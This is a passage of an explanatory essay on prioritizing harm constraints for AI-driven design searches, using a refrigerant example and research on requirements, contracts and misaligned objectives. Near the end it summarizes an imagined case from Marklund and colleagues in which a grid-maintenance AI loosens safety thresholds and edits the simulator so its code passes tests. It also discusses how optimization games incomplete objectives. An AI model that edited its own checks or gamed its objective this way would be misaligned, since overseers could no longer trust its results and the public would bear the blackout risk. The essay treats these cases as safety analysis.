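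### How software teams choose requirements

Software companies face a similar problem when customers ask for more features than the developers can build. *A Cost–Value Approach for Prioritizing Requirements* (Karlsson and Ryan, 1997) describes a method based on comparing requirements in pairs. People representing the customers rate how much more valuable one requirement is than another, from 1 for equal value to 9 for an extreme difference, and experienced engineers compare costs the same way. A calculation called the Analytic Hierarchy Process turns these ratings into each requirement's share of the total value and total cost, and the team plots these shares on a diagram.

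Karlsson and Ryan tried the method on two projects at the telecommunications company Ericsson. In the first, participants compared all 91 pairs of 14 requirements in about an hour. Leaving out three requirements would have kept 94% of the estimated value at 78% of the cost. In the second, with 11 requirements, leaving out the three with the lowest ratio of value to cost would have kept 95% of the value at 75% of the cost.

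These percentages come from the participants' ratings, so they show that some requirements looked like poor value to the participants, but not that customers were happier with the result. The studies had no comparison group, and in the first project the ratings were less consistent than the method recommends (a consistency ratio of 0.18, where the usual limit is 0.10). Participants also found the comparisons tedious. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of requirements, so a list of 50 suspected harms would need 1,225 comparisons for value and another 1,225 for cost.

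Rougher ratings may often be enough. Karlsson, Höst and Regnell (2006) applied the cost-value approach to four data sets and found that a ranking without distances between the levels led to largely the same selections. This supports using rankings for software features, but less so for harms whose losses differ by factors of ten or more, because a ranking leaves out the size of those differences.

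The diagram also doesn't account for which constraints fit together within the budget. Karlsson and Ryan treat a ratio of value share to cost share below 0.5 as low. For the refrigerant, only flammability falls below this, with 5% of the loss and 11% of the work. But the best set for a 20-week budget includes flammability and leaves out toxicity, which has a higher ratio of 0.7.

In *The Next Release Problem*, Bagnall, Rayward-Smith and Whittley (2001) stated the choice of which requirements to deliver as an optimization problem. They proved that it is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and compared several approximate methods on test cases. In their general version, a customer counts as satisfied only if the company delivers everything that customer requested, and some requirements depend on others.

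Dependencies can represent work that constraints share. Warming and the breakdown product share a week of modelling, which the team can list as a separate item that removes no loss itself but must come before either constraint. Warming then needs five more weeks and the breakdown product needs three. Counting the shared week only once leaves room for ozone in a budget of 30 weeks, so the best set removes 190 points instead of 160.

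Finding the best set used to be the hard part, but exact solvers can now do it quickly. *An Integer Linear Programming approach to the single and bi-objective Next Release* (Veerapen, Ochoa and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 2001 an exact solver took several hours on the more complex cases, or had not finished when researchers stopped it after 20 hours. By 2015, a newer version of the solver needed less than four seconds for large problems of this type. A team with a few dozen candidate constraints therefore has no reason to accept an approximate answer.

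However, these tests measured only how well the methods handle given numbers, not whether a company that used them would choose better features. The 2001 data no longer exist, and companies rarely publish their own, so Veerapen and colleagues used artificial data and bug reports from open-source projects such as Eclipse and Mozilla. They used the severity of a bug as the cost of a requirement and a random number as the profit from each customer.

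### Satisfying security requirements in part

Security requirements are closer to harm constraints than ordinary features are, because leaving one out can expose the whole system. Mougouei (2017), in *PAPS*, objects to dropping low-priority security requirements for this reason, and because other requirements may depend on them. Mougouei instead proposes weakening them where people can tolerate it. A set of rules combines each requirement's impact, cost and ease of implementation into a number between 0 and 1, and the team aims for that fraction of the requirement's ideal level.

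Mougouei applied this to one example, an online bank with 12 security requirements, and didn't measure whether the bank became safer. Some of the results make sense, such as a password policy with 36% of the ideal complexity. But the target for backup servers is 13% of the ideal number, which is less than one server unless the ideal is at least eight. The rules account for the cost of each requirement but don't compare the total with a budget.

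Splitting can still help when a constraint is too large to fit the budget. If the refrigerant team could write a narrower toxicity constraint, covering only liver damage, that took ten weeks and removed 50 of the 80 points, it could fit this constraint and all four others into a 25-week budget, for a total of 170 points instead of 142. Smaller pieces also make the per-week rule more reliable. But the split works only if liver damage can be modelled without most of the modelling for the other organs.

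### Contracts in which every clause costs something

Economists have studied a similar choice in contracts, where the parties can't afford to write down everything that might happen. Dye (1985), in *Costly Contract Contingencies*, modelled contracts in which contingencies are costly to include. Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, showed that the best contract can be incomplete in two ways. It may leave an action to the agent's discretion, or it may be rigid, meaning that an obligation doesn't vary enough with the circumstances.

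Battigalli and Maggi's *Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (2000) gives the example of an airport that wants a guard to search a passenger's bag if and only if the bag is red. Each simple sentence, such as "the passenger's bag is red", costs the same to write. A conditional clause needs two sentences, one for the event and one for the action, while a rigid clause, "search the passenger's bag", needs only one. If the contract has no clause, the guard does the opposite of what the airport wants.

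Suppose, using invented numbers, that each sentence costs 2 to write and three-quarters of bags are red. A rigid clause then produces the right action three times out of four. The table shows the airport's average gain per bag, minus the cost of writing, for three possible values of a right action.

| Value of the right action | Conditional clause | Rigid clause | No clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5.5 | 0 |
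| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The airport should write a conditional clause when a lot is at stake, a rigid clause when somewhat less is at stake, and nothing when the gain wouldn't cover the cost of writing a clause. The parties leave out contingencies where the right action adds little compared with the cost of describing it. Uncertainty makes conditional clauses more worthwhile. If only half the bags were red, the rigid clause would be wrong half the time, so a conditional clause would be worth writing for smaller gains.

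The refrigerant team's ozone constraint is a rigid clause, since it bans chlorine and bromine even in molecules that would do the ozone layer little damage. An exception for those molecules would allow more designs, but the team would have to model how long each one lasts. Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, predict that some contracts start with rigid clauses and gain conditions over time, and they cite a study of American natural gas contracts that found this pattern. A design team could likewise start with the ban and add the exception only if the ban excludes too many good refrigerants.

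The guard always does the wrong thing without a clause, whereas the refrigerant has a given harm only with probability p. Each constraint therefore benefits the team less than the airport model implies, unless harm coupling is strong.

The theory's explanatory power is open to dispute. Rasmusen (2001) objects that real contracts often omit contingencies, such as accidents and price changes, that a court could easily verify and another sentence or two could cover. Writing costs can't explain such gaps. They better explain leaving out a toxicity constraint that takes twenty weeks to formalize than an ozone constraint that takes one. Leaving out the ozone constraint would more likely be an oversight.

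Maskin and Tirole (1999) raise a deeper objection in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. In the standard models, people who can't describe future events in advance can still foresee what they stand to gain or lose. They could agree on a procedure for reporting what happened once they see it, which under the usual assumptions would work as well as a full description. A refrigerant team can't use this solution because it needs to exclude harmful designs before anyone observes the harm.

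The stakes may also matter less than the airport example suggests. In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) separate the cost of drafting a contract from the later cost of proving a breach. In their model, even a small drafting cost makes the best contract coarse, because each further distinction eventually adds less than it costs to write. Costs of proving a breach don't have this effect. They also find that contracts worth very different amounts can be equally vague, which fits the use of phrases like "reasonable care" in billion-dollar deals. The cost of formalizing a constraint is a drafting cost, so a high-stakes specification won't necessarily be detailed. A simpler reason is that, under a fixed budget, doubling every loss leaves the best set of constraints unchanged.

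### Incomplete contracts and AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this theory to the reward functions that tell an AI system what to pursue. They match each reason for an incomplete contract to a reason for a faulty reward. For example, designers can't foresee every side effect, just as people writing a contract can't think of every contingency. Designers also save on engineering, as lawyers save on drafting. The paper concludes that designers should expect rewards to be incomplete and plan for it.

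Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why people manage with incomplete contracts. If someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase later appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that other people would disapprove of breaking the vase and that a court might award damages. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. They conjecture that AI systems will need to learn how a community would judge an action that the reward doesn't cover. The paper offers an analogy and a research agenda but no experiment.

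Courts make short contracts safer in a similar way. *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts* (Shavell, 2006) shows that parties can write simpler contracts when they expect a court to interpret them, and that interpretation is better than enforcing contracts exactly as written. A proof checker enforces the specification exactly as written, even if an omission would be obvious to a judge. A design team therefore can't leave out as much as parties who can rely on a good court, unless a person reviews the design afterwards.

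### Whether some constraints should be mandatory

The knapsack formula lets the team trade any harm against any other, which some people would rule out for certain harms. In Karlsson and Ryan's second project, members ranked only new functions, because managers and customers agreed that developers had to fix all defects and improve performance regardless. Wiegers (1999), in *First Things First*, similarly advises separating the core functions that a feature needs to work at all from refinements that can wait. To make constraint i mandatory in the formula, the team sets xᵢ to 1 and chooses the other constraints as before with the remaining budget.

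People who favour mandatory constraints can point out that harms score lower on the per-week ratio when they are hard to formalize. Chronic toxicity scores only 4 points a week because the biology is difficult, but that difficulty doesn't make liver damage any less serious. The people who save time by leaving out a constraint are also usually not the people who bear the harm. And a team under pressure can convince itself that an inconvenient constraint deserves a lower p, whereas a fixed requirement is harder to argue away. The law may also make a constraint mandatory. The Montreal Protocol restricts substances that deplete the ozone layer, so a refrigerant that breaks its rules is unusable however well it scores on everything else.

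The argument against mandatory constraints is that they take up weeks the team could spend preventing other harms, which also have victims. With 20 weeks, requiring the toxicity constraint leaves no time for anything else, so the team removes 80 points instead of 120. If people can exempt their own concerns from the ranking, they will also be tempted to call everything mandatory, and the label doesn't help the team choose between two mandatory constraints when there isn't time for both.

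The team can at least measure the effect of a requirement by solving the problem with and without it. Requiring ozone lowers the total removed by at most 2 points for any whole number of weeks, so there is little reason to dispute it. The best set for 30 weeks leaves ozone out, but it removes only 2 points more than the best set that includes it. Requiring toxicity lowers the total by 40 points with 20 weeks and makes no difference with 25, because the best set for 25 weeks already includes it. With 15 weeks, toxicity cannot be included, so a team that treats it as mandatory has to find more time or abandon the search.

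Some disputes that seem to be about principle may be about the estimates. With 20 weeks, toxicity alone becomes the best choice if p is above 0.3 instead of 0.2, and both values fall within the plausible range given earlier, 0.05 to 0.4. Two people could therefore disagree about making the constraint mandatory only because one thinks the harm is more likely.

Requiring protection against a harm doesn't mean requiring a proof. Someone who insists that no toxic refrigerant reach the public could accept better laboratory tests instead of a formal toxicity constraint. If those tests cut the chance of missing the harm from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected loss would fall from 80 points to 16, and the team could spend its 20 weeks on the other four constraints.

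## How the design search shifts harm onto constraints left out

Formalizing one constraint can change the probability of other harms, which the calculations so far treat as fixed. When a constraint excludes the design that the AI would otherwise have returned, its replacement may have other harms. For example, a limit on warming favours molecules that react quickly in the air, and these also tend to burn more easily and turn into other substances sooner.

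Suppose the warming constraint raises the probability that the refrigerant is flammable from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of a persistent breakdown product from 0.4 to 0.8. The other invented figures stay the same.

| Suspected harm | Expected loss with no constraints | With the warming constraint | With the warming and breakdown-product constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 30 | 30 | 30 |
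| Warming | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Flammability | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Chronic toxicity | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Persistent breakdown product | 32 | 64 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 192 | 128 |

If probabilities were fixed, the warming constraint would cut the total from 200 to 152. Because the search shifts harm onto the constraints left out, it cuts the total only to 192, so six weeks of work remove 8 points instead of 48. The breakdown-product constraint removes 32 points by itself. Together the two remove 72, far more than 8 + 32, because the breakdown-product constraint excludes a harm that the warming constraint has made twice as likely.

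### One optimization inside another

The team chooses a set of constraints S, and the AI then chooses the best design that satisfies them. Mathematicians call this a two-level, or bilevel, problem:

- **The AI's choice:** x(S) is the design x that maximizes u(x), subject to every constraint in S.
- **The team's choice:** S minimizes R(S) = Σ pᵢ(S) × qᵢ × Lᵢ, subject to a total cost of at most B weeks.

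The value of adding a constraint is the expected loss from the design it excludes minus the expected loss from the design that replaces it. A list of suspected harms helps the team estimate the first loss, but they need to know something about the replacement design to estimate the second.

The difference can be negative. If the loss from a persistent breakdown product were 150 instead of 100, the warming constraint would raise the total expected loss by 8 points, even though it would rule out warming completely.

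Assuming fixed probabilities does the most damage when the budget is small, because no time is left to deal with the new harm. With seven weeks, a team that makes this assumption formalizes ozone and warming, expecting to remove 78 points, but removes only 38. Formalizing ozone and the breakdown product instead would have taken five weeks and removed 62. With 11 weeks, the assumption does no damage because the team formalizes ozone, warming and the breakdown product, which is the best set whether or not the probabilities are fixed.

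### Why one score per harm is not enough

How much the warming constraint helps depends on which other constraints are in the set, but a worksheet has room for only one number beside it. The constraint removes 8 points by itself, 40 if the team has already covered the breakdown product, and 48 if it has also covered flammability.

One remedy is to recalculate after each choice and take the constraint that now removes the most loss per week. This works in the example, where a team with 15 weeks picks ozone, then the breakdown product, then warming (by then worth 40 points for six weeks), and finally flammability.

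In general, though, this greedy method no longer guarantees a good result. When every item takes the same amount of work, greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. That guarantee requires that adding an item never lowers the total and that each item's gain never increases as the set grows, a property called submodularity. The breakdown-product constraint violates submodularity because its gain rises from 32 to 64 points once the warming constraint is in place.

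Greedy selection can fail. Suppose formalizing the breakdown-product constraint also makes warming certain, which raises the expected loss from warming from 48 to 80. Alone, the breakdown-product constraint now removes no expected loss and the warming constraint still removes 8 points, but together they still remove 72. A greedy team with ten weeks formalizes the ozone and flammability constraints, which removes 40 points, and never reaches the pair, which would have taken exactly ten weeks.

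The team could avoid this by evaluating whole sets, as it did for the knapsack problem. The arithmetic is still easy for five constraints, but the team would have to estimate many more probabilities. For five harms, it would need five probabilities if they are fixed and 80 if they depend on the set. For thirty harms, it would need about 16 billion. So the team needs a way to find which shifts matter without estimating them all.

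### What optimization does to attributes the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect harm to shift onto omitted constraints. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a machine optimizes an objective that includes only J of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum value.

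Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could improve its score by slightly lowering an unmentioned attribute and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the state would not be final.

They illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that optimizes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to 0, for a utility of 14.1.

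The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited damage. For every u, the set of affordable states with utility of at least u must be compact. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Compactness is also necessary for this result.

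In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In Neth's example, utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and the cost 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Maximizing happiness alone ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. This is a loss for a world that began at 3 and 3, but a small gain for one that began at 2 and 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't ensure that optimization makes things worse than they were. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimization can clearly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

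Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, optimization that runs to completion leaves things worse than doing nothing would. A refrigerant team can judge this condition more easily than compactness, because it only has to ask whether it would prefer its current refrigerant to a maximally toxic one, however efficient.

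Both sets of results assume that giving up an unmentioned attribute always improves the score. Applied to harm constraints, this means that allowing more of any omitted harm improves the score, which may not be true of toxicity. The models also let attributes trade off smoothly, whereas the AI chooses among separate molecules. The theorems therefore explain why harm tends to move to whatever the team left out, but they can't predict whether flammability rises to 0.9 or to 0.55. They also describe only where optimization ends, not how quickly it gets there.

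Employers face a version of this problem when they can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why an employer may pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend less time on everything the tests leave out, so weaker incentives on the measured task can protect the unmeasured ones. This relies on teachers doing some of the unmeasured work for a flat wage, and nothing comparable leads a design search to meet constraints it wasn't given.

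The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is to optimize less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under mild conditions, weak enough optimization can improve on doing nothing even if the objective carries very little information about what people want. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a system close to its starting behaviour or by stopping its training early. A refrigerant team could accept the first design that meets an efficiency target instead of asking for the most efficient one. The theorem doesn't establish how much optimization is too much, and a team that stops early gives up some efficiency.

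### The option next to the banned one

A shift can also bring back the same harm in a slightly different form. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when designers add a penalty to exclude the option a search favours, the new winner is often the most similar option that escapes the penalty. A system told to make people happy, and then forbidden to give them heroin, would probably find another chemical with much the same effect.

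Harm shifts in this way when a search picks options for their results, in a domain too complicated for anyone to describe all the neighbouring options. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a ban on the centre square has no loopholes, but the molecules people call "poisonous" form a very irregular region of chemical space, and a short rule will probably miss parts of it. The argument is informal, and its main evidence from practice is that people who obey only the letter of a law often respond to a ban by doing something just outside it.

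The heroin ban isn't a faithful constraint in the sense used here, because it excludes one cause of the harm and leaves others. A better-written constraint fixes that problem, but the shift from warming to flammability happens even if the warming constraint is perfect.

Yudkowsky prefers a whitelist, which allows only categories of options that people have already judged acceptable. A search for refrigerants, for example, could cover only chemical families with long safety records. A whitelist limits both kinds of shift, but it also excludes any good refrigerant from an unfamiliar family.

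Marklund and colleagues formalize the same worry as a lower bound on the information needed for a safe objective. Designers can usually patch any one failure once they know about it, but a complex world has too many possible failures to list in advance. Under their assumptions, the information needed is at least 1/p multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of bits it takes to identify a safe outcome. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any single outcome if it tried. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future history of prompts, data and logs, so p is tiny and the bound is very large.

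A refrigerant team needs to do much less to satisfy the bound. Chemists can make a large share of the small molecules they can specify, so 1/p is small. The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome, or one known group of outcomes, gives no information about the rest, but a rule such as "no chlorine" covers a vast number of molecules at once. The case against patching is therefore much stronger for an AI that acts in the world than for one that returns a small molecule.

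### Hazards, searches and adversaries

The formula p × q × L suits lightning better than burglars, because installing a lightning rod doesn't send lightning to another building, but a burglar who finds one building protected may try next door. After 2001, US agencies ranked terrorist targets with a nearly identical product, threat × vulnerability × consequence. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) showed how such methods can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most.

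Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker will strike one of two sites. The first has an 80% chance of being chosen and would mean a loss of 100, and the second has a 20% chance and would mean a loss of 90. The formula scores the sites at 80 and 18, so protecting the first seems to cut the expected loss from 98 to 18. But if the attacker then strikes the second site instead, the loss is 90, and the protection has reduced the expected loss by only 8. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommended two-level models instead, in which the defender first predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence.

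A committee of the US National Research Council argued that assigning probabilities to the actions of people who adapt is problematic. *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell et al., 2010) later defended the practice while acknowledging its limits. An analyst can still use probabilities if they depend on the defence, as pᵢ(S) does, because the error comes from holding them fixed.

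A design search falls between an adversary and a passive hazard. It responds to every constraint, as an adversary does, but it doesn't select for harm. It returns the most efficient design that the constraints still allow, which may or may not be dangerous. The table compares the three cases for the warming constraint. The comparison assumes that an adversary could always find a design with every harm the constraints allow, and that later checks catch harms as often as before.

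| | Passive hazard | Design search | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no constraints | 200 | 200 | 680 |
| Expected loss with the warming constraint | 152 | 192 | 600 |
| Loss removed | 48 | 8 | 80 |

The adversary's figures are too pessimistic for a design search, but they give an upper limit. No matter how the search shifts harm among the five suspects, the expected loss can't exceed the sum of q × L over the harms left out. That limit is 100 points if only ozone depletion is left out and 400 if only chronic toxicity is. A team with 20 weeks that wanted the lowest limit would therefore spend all of them on toxicity, which lowers the limit from 680 to 280. Formalizing the other four constraints instead would lower it only to 400, although it would remove more expected loss at the estimated probabilities.

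### From CFCs to flammable refrigerants

Refrigerants have a history of such replacements. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people or catch fire. Around 1930, chemists led by Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were nonflammable and low in toxicity, but scientists learned decades later that CFCs depleted the ozone layer. In the 1990s, manufacturers replaced CFCs and the related HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. In October 2016, nearly 200 countries agreed to reduce HFCs as well, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate-Friendlier Air Conditioning Chemicals Hard to Find, Study Shows*.

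CFCs were already warming the climate before the move to HFCs, and the most common CFCs warm it more per kilogram than the HFCs that generally replaced them. The new rules did not address warming, but the move to HFCs did not create the problem. The next step is a better example of a shift, because it brings back a harm that the industry had mostly eliminated.

In *Limited options for low-global-warming-potential refrigerants* (2017), McLinden, Brown and colleagues searched PubChem, a public database of chemical structures, for pure fluids that could replace HFCs in small air conditioners. Their filters included critical temperature, above which pressure cannot turn a gas into a liquid, and global warming potential (GWP), the warming a gas causes over 100 years compared with the same mass of carbon dioxide.

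| Filter | Molecules left |
|---|---|
| None | More than 60 million |
| At most 18 atoms, from eight chosen elements | 184,000 |
| Critical temperature between 320 and 420 kelvins, GWP below 1,000 | 138 |
| Chemically stable, not known to be highly toxic, adequate capacity and efficiency | 27 |

Every fluid with good efficiency and low toxicity was at least slightly flammable. McLinden and colleagues consider the list essentially complete, because only a limited number of small molecules can be stable, and they think it highly unlikely that anyone will find a better-performing pure fluid.

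Requiring a nonflammable fluid shifts the problem to other properties. One nonflammable candidate, R-1225ye(Z), has only about a quarter of the cooling capacity of R-410A, the HFC blend then standard in these systems. Its acute toxicity is low, but longer exposures to fairly low concentrations had toxic effects. A team that formalized only warming, flammability and acute toxicity could therefore have ended up with a chronically toxic refrigerant. Carbon dioxide is also nonflammable, but it works at such high pressures that manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment extensively.

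Manufacturers can compromise by blending a flammable fluid that causes little warming with a nonflammable one that causes more. The blend can be nonflammable with a GWP of around 500, or slightly flammable with a GWP of around 150. Safety codes could also change so that people can use flammable refrigerants safely, as NIST (2017), the US standards institute where most of the researchers worked, noted when it announced the results.

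### Adding constraints in rounds

The team doesn't have to predict the shifts if it can look at them. It can start with a few constraints and add others as the search reveals the need for them:

1. Formalize the constraints that take little work, such as the one for ozone.
2. Run the search and collect the leading designs.
3. Inspect those designs for every harm on the list.
4. If the best design has none of them, stop. Otherwise, formalize a constraint against a harm that it does have, and return to step 2.

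*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that designers of AI systems typically revise the objective several times to improve performance and reduce side effects.

The method closely resembles the cutting-plane method, a standard optimization technique for problems with too many constraints to write down. The solver ignores most of the constraints, finds the best solution, looks for a constraint that this solution violates, adds it and solves again. If the solution violates none, it is also the best solution to the full problem, because ignoring constraints can only expand the set of allowed solutions, so no solution that satisfies all of them could score higher.

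For the refrigerant, this could cut the expected work from 35 weeks to 11.5. If inspection is perfect and probabilities are fixed, the team formalizes each constraint only when the design has the harm, so the expected work is Σ pᵢ × cᵢ. Toxicity accounts for 16 of the 23.5 weeks saved. Shifts reduce the saving slightly. If the team needs the flammability constraint with probability 0.9 and the breakdown-product constraint with probability 0.8 whenever it has formalized warming, the expected work rises to about 13.4 weeks. The team then saves time only if all the rounds of inspection together take less than the remaining 21.6 weeks.

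The AI also doesn't have to prove anything until the last round. Before then, the team only needs to see which designs rank highest, and if an answer is wrong, it has to run at most one more search.

McLinden and colleagues saved work in a similar way. They tried to automate the toxicity screen with an EPA tool, but it rated perfluoroisobutene, an extremely toxic gas, as less deadly than R-134a, a refrigerant with very low toxicity. By then the other filters had left so few candidates that the researchers could check published toxicity data by hand, which they could not have done for 184,000 molecules.

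Adding constraints too early is also risky. An earlier screening with automatic filters for toxicity and flammability and a stricter limit on warming left only about a dozen viable fluids. For the later screening, the researchers dropped both filters and relaxed the warming limit to avoid excluding promising candidates too soon.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a related procedure works for objectives. At regular intervals, the person gives the machine a new objective that includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. As long as the machine wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between updates, utility rises at every step until too many attributes matter equally. If the machine can also keep the attributes left out of the objective constant, and each new objective pairs the attribute that matters most with the one that matters least, the process leads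 to the best possible state.

Neth replies that this assumes too much, because the person must be able to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters. People use incomplete objectives because they can't do that. Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which is to stop whenever things are getting worse, revise the objective and start again. The rule suits public policy better than refrigerants, because CFCs were in use for decades before anyone noticed the damage. A design team has to rely on tests to find out whether things are getting worse.

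### Finding out which constraints could matter

Inspection takes time too, so it helps to know in advance which constraints could make a difference. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) solved a similar problem for a robot that has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The robot doesn't know whether its user would mind a dirty carpet, a moved box or an open door, and it can ask about only a few of these before it sets off.

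The robot first plans as if everything were allowed. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then plans again with the carpet off limits. The new best route moves a box and opens a door, so these are relevant too. The robot tries further combinations until it finds no new relevant objects. Another box and another door aren't on the best route under any combination, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. A pruning rule lets it skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant objects.

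A refrigerant team could do the same with rough filters in place of formal constraints. McLinden and colleagues estimated warming from molecular structure alone, and their estimates were typically off by a factor of three, which was accurate enough for screening. The team could run the search with each combination of filters and note which harms the leading designs have. This would show which constraints are worth formalizing and give a first estimate of the shifts in harm. It wouldn't work for chronic toxicity, because nobody has a reliable filter for it.

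If the robot can ask about only k objects, it has to choose which ones. For each possible choice, it finds the worst case, which is the set of permissions under which a different choice of questions would have improved the route the most. That improvement is the maximum regret, and the robot picks the questions that make it smallest, without needing any probabilities.

The refrigerant team can use the same rule to choose between toxicity and the other four constraints when it has 20 weeks. The other four remove 120 points. Toxicity removes between 20 and 160, because its probability could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.4. The maximum regret is 160 − 120 = 40 points for choosing the four and 120 − 20 = 100 points for choosing toxicity, so the rule favours the four. The worst-case limit favoured toxicity because under it every probability could rise to 1.

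Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten randomly placed carpets. It found the best questions in every case they could check by exhaustive search. A greedy heuristic, which builds the list of questions step by step, did about as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets. The heuristic did worse when the robot could ask about somewhat more, and the choice of method made little difference when it could ask about nearly all of them.

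The order of the questions matters when the robot doesn't yet know of any acceptable route. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, give an example with two routes. Both cross object 1, and each also crosses an object the other doesn't. The user permits object 1 with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6. Asking about the likelier objects first takes 2.24 questions on average, while starting with object 1 takes 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes. Likewise, a team should look early at any harm that all its leading designs share. If every efficient refrigerant that causes little warming is flammable, strict limits on both warming and flammability will leave no design, and the team should find this out before it spends weeks on the other constraints.

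Greedy questioning is theoretically justified in the 2020 paper because one answer never changes the others and the gains from further questions can only shrink. This isn't true of constraints on a design search, as the breakdown product showed. Formalizing too few constraints allows harm, because the design search may use anything the team hasn't forbidden. Asking too few questions instead makes the robot slow, since it leaves alone anything it hasn't had permission to change.

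The team also needs a rule for when to stop. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* describes a method that ends questioning once the maximum regret falls to an acceptable level. For the refrigerant, the team would stop when no other use of the remaining weeks could turn out much better, even in the worst plausible case.

### Where rounds go wrong

The cutting-plane argument needs an inspection that finds a violated constraint whenever there is one. A laboratory test can miss violations, and repeated rounds make its mistakes more serious. Suppose a test misses half of all toxic designs and never gives a false alarm. If one design in five is toxic, 11% of the designs that pass are toxic. But if a patch has moved the search into a chemical family where nine in ten designs are toxic, 82% of the designs that pass are toxic. Because the team searches again after every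 rejection, it will eventually receive a toxic design that the test misses.

Later checks may not help either. If the final safety check repeats the test used during the rounds, any toxic design that reaches it has already passed that test and will probably pass again. The chance q that later checks miss the harm is then close to 1, instead of the 0.5 in the original table. A team can guard against this by saving one independent test for the final check and never using its results to guide the search.

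Each patch can also replace a visible harm with one that is harder to detect. Later checks catch flammability 90% of the time but catch the breakdown product only 20% of the time. The flammability constraint removes 10 points, and a rise in the breakdown product's probability from 0.4 to 0.525 would cancel that reduction. Marklund and colleagues describe an extreme, imagined case in which an AI maintains the software for an energy grid. The AI is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

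Unfamiliar designs make detection harder still. The screening by McLinden and colleagues found six molecules that nobody had publicly considered as refrigerants and that had almost no safety data. Two of them performed about as well as propane, and the researchers asked why anyone would accept unknown risks when propane, though somewhat more flammable, is so well understood. A team could account for this by assigning a higher q to every harm when a patch pushes the search towards little-studied molecules.

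Working in rounds also conflicts with the earlier advice to finish each constraint before the search begins, so that nobody copies a design's faults into it. But waiting gives the team better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that, for the same reason, parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps for a court to fill. The team can keep most of both benefits if the people who inspect designs tell the people who write constraints only which harm they found. A writer who knows that the last design was flammable, but hasn't seen its structure, is also less likely to write a rule that excludes only that molecule and still allows similar ones.

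A team with a fixed budget can also run out of time to formalize a constraint that its last patch made necessary. If it has seven weeks and spends them on ozone and warming, it ends up with a refrigerant that has an 80% chance of leaving a persistent residue, twice the original figure. Before formalizing the warming constraint, it should run the search with a rough warming filter and check whether the leading designs leave that residue. If they do, it should set aside four weeks to formalize the breakdown product constraint, or formalize that constraint before warming if it doesn't have time for both.

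## Giving some constraints less than a full proof

A team can still do something about the harms it has no time to formalize. One team spent seven weeks on ozone and warming and ended up with a refrigerant that would probably leave a persistent residue. That team could have spent a few minutes writing a request for reviewers to look for such residues.

Any treatment of a constraint removes some share e of the expected loss p × q × L. Proving a faithful constraint gives e = 1, and doing nothing gives e = 0. Five kinds of treatment fall between these, listed roughly from least to most specialist work.

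### A written rule for reviewers

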